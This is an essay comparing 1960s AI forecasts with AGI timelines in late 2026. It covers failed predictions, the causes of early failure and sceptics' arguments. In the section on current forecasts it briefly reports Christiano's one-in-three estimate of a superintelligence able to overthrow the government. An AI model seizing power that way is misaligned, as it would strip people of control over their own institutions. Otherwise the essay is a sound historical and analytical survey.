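# Do today's short AGI forecasts repeat the mistakes of 1960s AI optimism?

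## What was predicted in the 1960s, and what is predicted now?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work a human can. Between about 1956 and 1973, several founders of AI research, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, expected machines roughly like this within a few decades, but they did not arrive. In the 2020s, many forecasters again have short timelines, meaning they think AGI will probably arrive within about ten years. By late 2026, some were talking about one or two years.

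Researchers in the 1960s mostly practised symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people write by hand. Today's leading systems are language models, neural networks that acquire their abilities by training on large amounts of text. Despite this difference, the optimism of the 1960s is a closer parallel to today's than the AI boom of the early 1980s. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many famous AI predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, concluded that the 1980s boom mostly concerned "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial jobs.

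People who doubt short timelines often begin with the 1960s. They take an outside view, which means forecasting from the track record of similar cases, and past confident announcements of thinking machines have turned out badly. Most people who publish short timelines take an inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the particular case, such as how fast current systems are improving. A 2020 post on the blog Conversable Economist revisits Simon's predictions and concludes that old over-optimism does not prove present optimism baseless, but does suggest that even a field's top experts can be excited enough to understate its difficulties. How well that lesson applies today depends on what the experts of the 1960s actually predicted, which popular accounts get partly wrong.

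### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, his colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The journal *Operations Research* printed it early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), so later writers give either year. Simon told his audience, who worked on the mathematics of planning and scheduling, that their methods had so far handled only "well-structured" problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known calculation. He said most important decisions are "ill-structured". For example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than a number, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system.

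Research had now begun to reveal how people handle such problems, the two men argued. People use heuristics, rules of thumb that often help and guarantee nothing, and a computer can follow heuristics too. Hence Simon's summary: "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He warned the audience that successful examples were still very few. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another program learned to tell an O from an A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played decent checkers, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music. From these cases, and from the speed of research, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years:

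1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

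The deadline passed in November 1967 with no computer champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, so the wait was about four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post from a few months after the match, Sullivan (1997) pointed out that no major chess organisation had put its title at stake, though most people regarded Kasparov as the best human player.

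Sullivan's nearest match for the theorem prediction came in 1996, twenty-nine years late, when automated reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. The software found the proof, but Herbert Robbins had supplied the statement, so the case counts only if "discover" is read generously. AI systems have since solved far more famous open problems, also posed by people.

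The predictions about music and psychology are hard to score. In 1997, Sullivan could not name anything that fulfilled the music forecast. Simon and Newell never specified which critics counted, or how many, and Simon had already told his audience that a competent judge found the ILLIAC's output aesthetically interesting, so a lenient referee could have declared success that same night. Sullivan thought computer models of thought had become influential in psychology by 1997, but that the field was too varied for a verdict on "most theories". Influence is much less than the two men had forecast, and there is no particular year in which the prediction came true.

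All four goals are narrower than AGI. Simon gave no date for general ability, saying only that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser reads this remark, next to the ten-year predictions, as optimism about the next few decades. At least one mathematician, Bellman, was unimpressed. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958), in the same journal, offered "Never make negative predictions" as a "Principle of Optimism" for anyone who wants honour as a prophet in his own time.

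### Dates for a human-level machine

In 1960, Simon made a broader prediction, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 if counted from the text's 1965 reprint. Critics of AI forecasting quote this sentence more than almost any other, usually without its context. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, which is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party to a division of labour does what it is relatively best at, even if one party is better at everything. Simon expected people to keep jobs that require responding flexibly to rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had a human-level machine in mind.

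Simon separates what machines will be able to do "technologically" from what people will go on doing "economically", and his sentence about any work is a technological claim. The full passage therefore shows that he did not predict a world without human workers by 1980, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good was more careful, attaching margins of error to his dates. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed this would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He thought such a machine could then design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1962 he described a route in which the hard step was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small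 lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. He predicted the outcome for 1978, at a price of about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten.

In 1965 Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", would more probably than not be built before the century ended. In 1970 he gave a date of 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than the central date he had given in 1962. No such machine had been built by 2004, the end of that range.

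Minsky, who died in 2016, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he made a firmer prediction that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He cited programs that played games and learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary-language expressions. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended in the 1990s.

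The most extravagant quotation from the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. It quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent much time with Darrach, said the reporter had described demonstrations that never happened and had invented quotations or taken them out of context. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could roam the moon for months. According to a later historian, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

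Muehlhauser is more cautious about Minsky's later claim that he had always shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years". The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy saying anything similar dates from 1977. Neither shows what the two men expected in the 1960s. McCarthy, another founder of the field, ran the Stanford AI project, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that McCarthy had founded it in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's best-attested forecast is the 1967 sentence, which is still bold.

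### Doubters, and a survey

Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI research its name, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue that progress would be faster and said he was not convinced. Minsky offered bets on what the computers of the day could do with the right programs. "These are nice bets," Pierce answered, "but how long do we have to wait?" In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an estimate, made for the Air Force, that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He thought this left about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners,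 but added that it might be 10 or 500.

Most early publications on AI contain no forecast of its pace. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write down their views. If so, the surviving quotations make the field look more optimistic than it was.

The one survey of the time fits that suggestion. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computing systems would reach adult human intelligence. Within 20 years was the answer of 27%, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said later (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Nearly three-quarters therefore rejected the kind of timeline Simon had given in 1960. However, the survey came at the very end of the optimistic period, and some respondents may have become less optimistic by then. They also weren't asked how confident they were.

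The survey complicates the case for both sides of the present argument. It shows that Simon and Minsky's views were not typical of their colleagues'. But 59% of respondents were also too optimistic, because they chose periods that ended by 2022, and no adult-level machine had been built by then.

### Forecasts standing in late 2026

Present AGI forecasts can be compared only after establishing what each forecaster means by AGI, because some people now apply the term to products already on sale. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked if this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler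 (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took that reply as a sign that the term had become marketing. OpenAI also has a more concrete target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss. Since OpenAI has yet to automate its own researchers, it has not yet built AI that does essentially all human intellectual work.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In an October 2026 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he said he expected AGI in two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity,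 as Einstein did by 1915. Few humans would pass this test, so it is stricter than his definition.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at Davos in January 2025 of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. Altman said the same month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*), but he gave no year.

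Independent forecasters have published some of the nearest dates and explained more of their reasoning. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project and published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August the AI Futures Project had called this later milestone "AGI" and defined it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than matching an ordinary professional.

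Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs and the speed-up that staff report from using it. Their methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They acknowledged that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

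*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, there would be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Such a system would have to be far more capable than AGI.

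In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dated 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years at most, and possibly in a couple of months. AI would then match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Until recently, Patel had expected a longer wait. Patel reasons by analogy with mathematics, where AI very quickly became strong at well-defined problems and even solved a Millennium Prize problem. Much AI research also consists of well-defined problems, in which researchers try a change and measure whether training improves. Patel argues that once AI does this work, many years of progress will fit into one.

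Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this last step. In a discussion on 27 November that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, meaning it is as likely to come before that year as after. He and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about what happens if the supply of computing hardware and data stays fixed while AI improves its own software. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that this feedback loop will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, because he finds the evidence that the loop would go that far too weak. He still expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

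Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted a date nearer the middle. In January 2026, about nine months before METR's findings on Anthropic, they expected strong AGI in November 2033, according to Wiblin.

Like Simon and Minsky, the laboratory heads, professional forecasters and podcast guests are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and the caution about who chooses to publish a date applies to them too. Even so, the sceptics in this group give much shorter forecasts than past sceptics did. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is fourteen years away, which is longer than what people usually call a short timeline, but a fourteen-year forecast in 1972 would have placed him among the most optimistic 27%.

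The newer forecasts also include more probabilities, though Good was giving ranges in 1959. Unlike the older forecasts, they include a condition such as "unless someone slows development down". The condition is reasonable, but it makes a missed forecast harder to score, since the forecaster can attribute AGI's late arrival to policy.

| Forecaster and date | Target | Horizon | Stated basis | Stated uncertainty |
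|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Chess title, new theorem, music, psychology | 10 years | A few working programs; speed of research | No probabilities; a warning that examples were few |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 20 years | His own argument about technology | None in the forecast |
| Good, 1959 to 1970 | Useful artificial brain, later an ultraintelligent machine | 16 to 24 years for his central dates | Personal guess; in 1962 a route from lizard to infant to Newton | A factor of 1.5 (1959); 10 years either way (1970) |
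| Minsky, 1967 | Nearly all "compartments of intellect" | A generation | Programs for games, mathematics and language | None; "I am convinced" |
| 67 computer scientists, 1972 | Adult human level | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50, 42% later | Expert opinion | Spread of answers only |
| OpenAI, goal restated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal | Altman says the company may miss it |
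| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2 to 3 years | Personal judgement, in an interview | A one-year range |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher; then AI that automates all white-collar work | 2027; before 2028 | METR's findings on Anthropic; several extended trends | "Likely" for the first, 35 to 65% for the second, without a deliberate slowdown |
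| Patel, November 2026 | Best human experts in every field | By 2030 | AI's progress in mathematics; faster AI research | Plausibly as early as 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Weak evidence for a software feedback loop | Median date; about 20% for AI beyond any human expert before 2029 |

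## Why did the early forecasts fail?

Two official reviews judged early AI's results disappointing before most of the forecasters' deadlines arrived. The first, by a US National Academy of Sciences committee in 1966, covered machine translation, which the US government had funded generously. The committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". According to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

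Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the second review, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who worked outside AI. He spent two months reading the literature and questioning researchers. He saw some respectable progress in automation for particular purposes and in computer models of the brain and mind, but almost none in the general-purpose programs that were supposed to unite the field. He wrote that the goal "seems as remote as ever". In 1972, some of his correspondents were still predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s. British academics then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

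The two reviews, and what researchers wrote around them, suggest eight causes for the failure.

### Success in toy domains

A toy domain is a small, closed, fully specified world in which a program succeeds by methods that may fail outside it. The most famous example is the "blocks world" of SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT and described in his doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971). The user and the program exchanged typed messages in ordinary English while a simulated arm moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a table on a screen.

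SHRDLU had no camera. Winograd supplied the scene as a list of facts, such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2". He also wrote procedures for acting on the scene, which could call one another. When a user typed "pick up a big red block", the program went through roughly these steps:

1. A grammar procedure split the sentence into a verb and a noun phrase, and other procedures checked that the combination made sense.
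2. The program turned the noun phrase into a search through its facts for something that was a block, red and big.
3. The procedure for grasping checked that the arm could move this block and was not already holding something.
4. Another procedure checked whether the block supported anything. It found a green block on top, so it called a further procedure to find an empty space and put the green block there.
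5. With the top clear, the arm took hold of the red block, and the program printed "OK".

SHRDLU recorded which goal had led to each action, so it could also explain its actions. Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) reproduces a dialogue in which the user keeps asking why SHRDLU made one small move. Each answer gives the next higher goal, until the program replies "because you asked me to". The user also taught SHRDLU the word "steeple" by defining it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU then built one.

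Lighthill noted that some researchers discouraged about AI grew optimistic again after reading the thesis. He thought they were mistaken, because each of the steps above depended on the world being small. SHRDLU could work out which pyramid a user meant by checking a handful. It could rule out a table picking things up because Winograd had labelled "table" as inanimate. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it printed "I don't know", because the scene contained no example and the program could not inspect its own procedures.

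Winograd deliberately limited his program to a toy domain. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973), he explained that nobody could yet give a program everything a person brings to a conversation, so he had picked "a tiny bit of the world to talk about". He also warned that a program can look impressive because its author chose the problem carefully. His laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* described research centres that had declined after an apparently successful experiment, because nobody there understood why the program worked and so nobody saw its limits. The mistake was to predict the date of human-level AI from results in toy domains, even though building those domains was a sensible way to do research.

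The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this error the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. He began criticising AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and was still finding new instances of the fallacy decades later in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012). Muehlhauser read the 1965 report half a century after it was written and judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had mostly ignored or misrepresented the report.

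Dreyfus also got things wrong. He often wrote that some ability was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to computers following hand-written rules, and today's language models run on digital computers. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since done. Lighthill made a similar mistake when he called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach".

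Pointing out the fallacy removes one reason to expect success, but it doesn't give a reason to expect failure, because some first steps do lead to the goal. In 1972 the best chess programs played like English county club players, and masters beat them easily. Programs of the same broad type, which searched ahead and scored the resulting positions, kept improving until one beat Kasparov.

### Combinatorial explosion and weak computers

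Lighthill singled out one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows extremely fast as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program has ten options at every step. To look five steps ahead, it must examine 10^5, or 100,000, states, which takes one second on a computer that checks 100,000 states a second. To look twenty steps ahead, it must examine 10^20 states, which takes the same computer about 30 million years. Even a computer a million times faster would need about 30 years.

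A demonstration at depth five therefore doesn't show how hard the problem becomes at depth twenty. For the same reason, discarding bad options early helps much more than buying a faster machine. If a rule of thumb reduces the ten options at each step to three, twenty steps produce about 3.5 billion states, which the original slow computer can get through in under ten hours.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy), a reply to Lighthill, John McCarthy objected that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem-proving. Lighthill had already argued in his report that the heuristics that worked contained a great deal of human expertise about one type of problem. In chess, for example, people had worked out which features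 of a position mattered and how much weight each deserved. Both men can be right, since researchers knew about the explosion but underestimated how much work it would take to avoid it in each new field.

Computers were also very weak. SHRDLU had a vocabulary of 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process a sentence, and Lighthill observed that a large computer was only just sufficient for this slow conversation about blocks. Lack of computing power is a separate cause from the combinatorial explosion, because faster computers help blind search only a little but greatly help other methods, such as training neural networks.

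### Knowledge that nobody had written down

The early translation projects combined a dictionary with rules for rearranging words. Winograd's lectures show why this was not enough. "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river" have what looks like the same grammar, but "the cook" names the buyer and "the river" names a place. A translator has to know that rivers don't buy things, and the programs lacked that knowledge. Winograd wrote in his thesis that this same problem had stopped every project.

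Commonsense knowledge is hard to give a program because people use so much of it without noticing. Another of Winograd's examples is the remark "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" refers to the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but to the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. The listener needs to know that people mend tables but not bottles, that a broken bottle spills its contents, that cola damages a polished surface, and that people tend to explain their requests. Winograd admitted that SHRDLU's rules covered only a tiny part of this knowledge.

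The same accident illustrates the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. It is the difficulty of telling a rule-based system what stays unchanged, or is irrelevant, when something happens. A program might store the room as a list of facts. After the bottle breaks, the table is wet and the letter on it is ruined, but the toolbox is still in the cupboard and the walls are still white. A person wouldn't bother to think about the walls, but in formal logic the statement that a bottle broke implies nothing about them, so somebody has to add a rule that breaking a bottle does not change the colour of walls. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, the program could need up to 100,000 such rules.

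If a program assumes that everything stays the same unless stated otherwise, nobody has to tell it that a spilled drink leaves the walls where they were. But the same rule leaves a letter in the path of the spill marked as dry, unless somebody has remembered to write down that liquids spread and spoil paper. Winograd could list by hand everything that a move would change in the blocks world, but nobody could do that for a kitchen.

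### Faith in a few general methods

Early researchers had a reason for thinking they could avoid all this labour. According to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that the strings of bits inside a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world, and that programs could supply the rules relating these symbols to one another. Many of their colleagues also believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that studying chess was as good a way as any to find them. They overlooked the fact that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else, according to a history of the period that Muehlhauser quotes.

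McCarthy traced some of the failed forecasts directly to this belief. He wrote that every so often a researcher invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once somebody has put in the relevant knowledge. His examples included PLANNER, the language SHRDLU used for reasoning, and Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. In both cases, the inventors' confidence led to published predictions of what computers would do and when. McCarthy thought the predictions might have come true if the schemes had been as good as their inventors believed.

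The programs that worked well tended to be specialised. Lighthill's favourite was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It succeeded because it drew on a very detailed study of the chemistry. Lighthill concluded that the field would break up into specialities. McCarthy disagreed. He thought one of the general schemes would most likely prove adequate eventually, but he asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

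### Names, patrons and the lack of a yardstick

Some of the optimism came from vocabulary. When a user told SHRDLU "the blue pyramid is mine", it printed "I understand" after simply adding an entry about ownership to its database. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later used the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels that imply a program has an ability nobody has shown it to have.

Researchers had a financial reason to promise too much. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

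Finally, the forecasters had no measured rate of progress to extrapolate. In 1964 a program called STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English. Another from about the same time, SIR, answered questions such as whether a nostril is part of a professor. Several years later, SHRDLU stacked blocks. Each was an advance, but they did different things, so nobody could plot them on one scale to see how fast the field was moving. McCarthy complained that many papers only announced that a computer had done something new, often without a coherent account of how. A commenter on the forum post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that optimism was reasonable given how much the previous decade had achieved. Perhaps it was, but an impression of progress gave no basis for a date. Even in chess, where programs could be compared with human players, McCarthy saw no way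 to say when they would reach master level. He had bet £250 that they would be better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and he lost.

### Checking for the same causes today

Each cause would leave evidence if it were distorting forecasts now.

| Cause of the early failure | Evidence that it is at work today |
|---|---|
| Toy domains | Systems that do well on tests fail at the same kind of work in ordinary workplaces |
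| Combinatorial explosion | Success collapses as tasks get longer, and large increases in computing power add only a few steps |
| Too little computing power | Credible estimates of what AGI requires are far beyond what developers can build by the forecast date |
| Commonsense knowledge and the frame problem | Systems misjudge everyday situations that nobody prepared them for, and people must repair each error separately |
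| Faith in general methods | Developers claim to have one general method but have to build a special system for each new field |
| Misleading names | A forecast loses its force when a plain description of what the system does replaces words such as "reasoning" |
| Incentives to promise | People who gain from short timelines forecast shorter ones than equally well-informed people who do not |
| No measured rate of progress | Forecasters have no repeated measurements on one scale, or the scale does not track the ability they are forecasting |

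Writers on the period weigh the causes differently, so the table does not rank them. Lighthill put the combinatorial explosion first, McCarthy complained of overconfident general schemes, and an article in The Conversation emphasises that the programs knew nothing about their subject matter. Historians also disagree about when the optimism ended. The textbook that Muehlhauser cites describes 1966 to 1973 as "a dose of reality", but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, considered 1975 to 1985 a boom. The argument extends to the present, and *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget".

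Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, because there is only one historical episode to study and the causes acted together. To talk about a whole house, SHRDLU would have needed more memory, much more hand-written knowledge and better ways of limiting its searches, and nobody can test how the 1960s would have gone with only one of these. Showing that computers are now fast enough, for example, doesn't establish that a short timeline is right, since another cause might have been enough to make the early forecasts fail. Today's forecasts could also succeed even if one of the old causes is still present, because that cause may have mattered little the first time.

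## What do sceptics say is being repeated?

Sceptics who compare today's forecasts with those of the 1960s make three claims. Some argue that confident forecasts of human-level AI have failed for decades, so the current ones probably will too. Others think forecasters are again making the reasoning errors that misled Simon and Minsky. A third group accepts that AI is heading roughly where the optimists say, but expects it to get there more slowly and less evenly.

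Each claim depends on different evidence. The argument from shared causes would not apply to a forecaster who avoided every old error, but the record of past forecasts would be just as bad. Someone who finds both arguments weak can still think that today's forecasters are in too much of a hurry.

### The argument from the record

A simple version of this argument, published in The Conversation, is that today's confidence echoes promises researchers made nearly 60 years ago. The article defines AGI as including self-awareness, which current forecasts do not require.

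The argument is stronger when it rests on several separate failures. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a cycle of "AI springs" and "AI winters". She recounts that the US Navy demonstrated an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious. Symbolic AI came next, followed in the 1980s by expert systems, Japan's huge Fifth Generation project and a second round of neural networks. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was told to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Each wave relied on different techniques and ended in disappointment, which suggests that the fault may lie in how people forecast.

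Her history also complicates Claude Shannon's reputation as a doubter, which rests on what he wrote in 1963. In 1961 he confidently expected a laboratory to produce something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. He may have changed his mind, or he may not have expected the robot to be very clever.

However, some forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made fun of two of them in a magazine column, *AI: great expectations* (Brooks, 1988). In 1949 Edmund Berkeley had imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In 1962, according to Brooks, a Stanford professor had predicted that programming would be obsolete within a year because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column 37 years later, he conceded that both men were "directionally right", since machines now transcribe,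 translate and write programs. He also reread the professor's paper and admitted that his column had overstated the paper's claims.

Brooks still thinks neither man had any real way of knowing when such machines would come. The professor, Bernard Widrow, was planning a machine with 1,500 adjustable weights, and language models needed more than a billion times as many. An error of that kind makes a short timeline wrong, even if the direction is right. The argument from past forecasts would weaken if recent ones kept coming true on time, and its strength also depends on which past cases are counted.

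### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell's main argument is about shared causes. She names four mistaken assumptions that she thinks experts still make.

The first is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term she notes he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was called a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

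Another is that the same tasks are easy or hard for both people and machines. Mitchell thinks the reverse is closer to the truth, because people do not notice how much work goes into seeing, walking or talking. Simon once said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to recognise your mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), suggested AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains, but Mitchell, following the psychologist Gary Marcus, thought charades would be much harder for a machine.

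Mitchell also warns against wishful mnemonics, names that describe what a program is hoped to do rather than what it does. In 1976 McDermott advised programmers who had named a procedure "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood anything. Mitchell finds the same habit in IBM's claim that Watson could "read" medical texts, and in tests that are named after general skills, such as reading comprehension, but measure only limited versions of them.

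The last fallacy Mitchell identifies is that intelligence is all in the brain. Newell and Simon believed that machines could become intelligent by manipulating symbols, without a body. More recent writers have estimated how much computing power would match a brain, as if a machine with that much power would lack only the right software. Mitchell cites research suggesting that abstract thought relies on brain structures tied to the senses and movement, and she doubts that intelligence can be separated from emotions and social life.

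A forum post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, replies to each point. The reviewer accepts that the first-step fallacy is real. The reviewer also accepts that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, but thinks today's researchers already know this well. The reviewer disagrees that GPT-3 was almost as narrow as a chess program. If a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%, then GPT-3 has 1,000 times as much as the chess program and is still a factor of 100 short. These percentages are invented and only illustrate the disagreement.

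The reviewer rejects the fourth fallacy most firmly, arguing that even if the body does some of our thinking, that might only mean a machine needs 2, 10 or 100 times more computing power than the brain alone. A commenter offers a better reason to care about bodies. A child who pushes a block, and then doesn't, can compare the two results and learn about cause and effect. The commenter adds that a very accurate simulation might teach a machine the same thing.

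Part of Mitchell's case has weakened since 2021. She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and language models now do it fluently without bodies. But success in mathematics fits her argument, since she considered difficult mathematics relatively easy for machines. Better evidence against her would be robots that can cope with unfamiliar homes, or models that reliably apply what they have learned to situations unlike their training.

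### Brooks's seven errors, and steam

Brooks (2017) also argued from shared causes, in an essay on seven ways of mispredicting AI:

1. **Overestimating and underestimating.** People expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. GPS came close to cancellation several times before it became indispensable.
2. **Imagining magic.** If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he would have no idea what it couldn't do, or that it needed recharging. People are in the same position with imagined future AI.
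3. **Confusing performance with competence.** A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee also knows that nobody can eat a Frisbee. The image-labelling software of 2017 did not.
4. **Suitcase words.** Words like "learn" pack together many abilities, and a machine that earns the word may have only one of them.
5. **Exponentials.** The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 by 2017, but the best iPhone then held 256. Customers had stopped asking for more once their whole music collection fitted.
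6. **Hollywood scenarios.** Films add one astonishing machine to a world that is otherwise unchanged. In reality, people would adapt to many weaker machines first.
7. **Speed of deployment.** Tesla's car factory was hiring technicians for a type of controller introduced in 1968.

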